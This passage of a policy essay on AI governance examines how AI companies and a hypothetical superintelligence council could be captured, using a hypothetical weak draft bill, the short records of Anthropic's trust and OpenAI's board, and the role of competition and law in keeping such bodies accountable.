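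### When a company drafts its own regulation

Companies can also try to shape the laws that restrain them. Stead and Hobbs list corporate capture of governance bodies among the ways AI could concentrate political power. In a hypothetical case, a leading AI company privately circulates a draft bill weaker than one already before the legislature. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model would soon cause a catastrophe.

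Stigler would have expected an established company to ask for rules that keep out competitors. This provision would not obviously do that, since making it hard to block a model would help every developer, including new ones. The draft would show only that a company had tried to influence the law, as companies and charities routinely do. That would not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, which requires policy to have moved away from the public interest.

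The company might have written a modest bill because it thought legislators would pass nothing stronger, or because it hoped to prevent a stronger one. Its later conduct could show which. If a stronger bill had enough votes to pass, a company with the first motive would support it or at least not oppose it, while a company with the second would lobby against it. Earlier drafts might also show who asked for the weaker clauses, and why.

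A council that made the law would not need to lobby. Drafts written by companies would matter more before a council exists, when the companies that might build its superintelligence could also help write its charter.

### What a few young companies can tell us

Anthropic's trust was about three years old at the flotation. A trust with a 50 percent risk of capture every year would have a one in eight chance of avoiding capture for three years. To be 95 percent confident that the yearly risk was below 1 percent, researchers would need to observe about 300 years without a capture, in one institution or across many similar ones.

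The known cases are also a biased sample. Newspapers report a dismissal or a boardroom quarrel, but they may never hear about a trustee who quietly talked a company out of a reckless release. The cases are therefore better evidence of how these bodies can be captured than of how often it happens. Incumbents can choose their successors or decide which evidence the public may read, and neither method depends on the company being small, young or short of money.

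Other pressures come from competition and would disappear without it. OpenAI and Anthropic can lose customers and investors to each other and to Google, which gives them a reason to release products early. A council with no rival would not have that reason, so a company's cutting corners to win a race is weak evidence of what the council would do. But competition also gives employees other places to work. OpenAI's staff could threaten to resign in 2023 because Microsoft had jobs waiting for them. A dismissed safety researcher can look for work at another laboratory, while the council's critics would have no other superintelligence to work on.

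Much of what outsiders know about these bodies is also public because of the law. Attorneys general had a say in OpenAI's restructuring, and securities rules required Anthropic to explain who would control it before it could sell shares to the public. A council above the law would disclose only what it chose to, unless its charter required the superintelligence to publish the rest.
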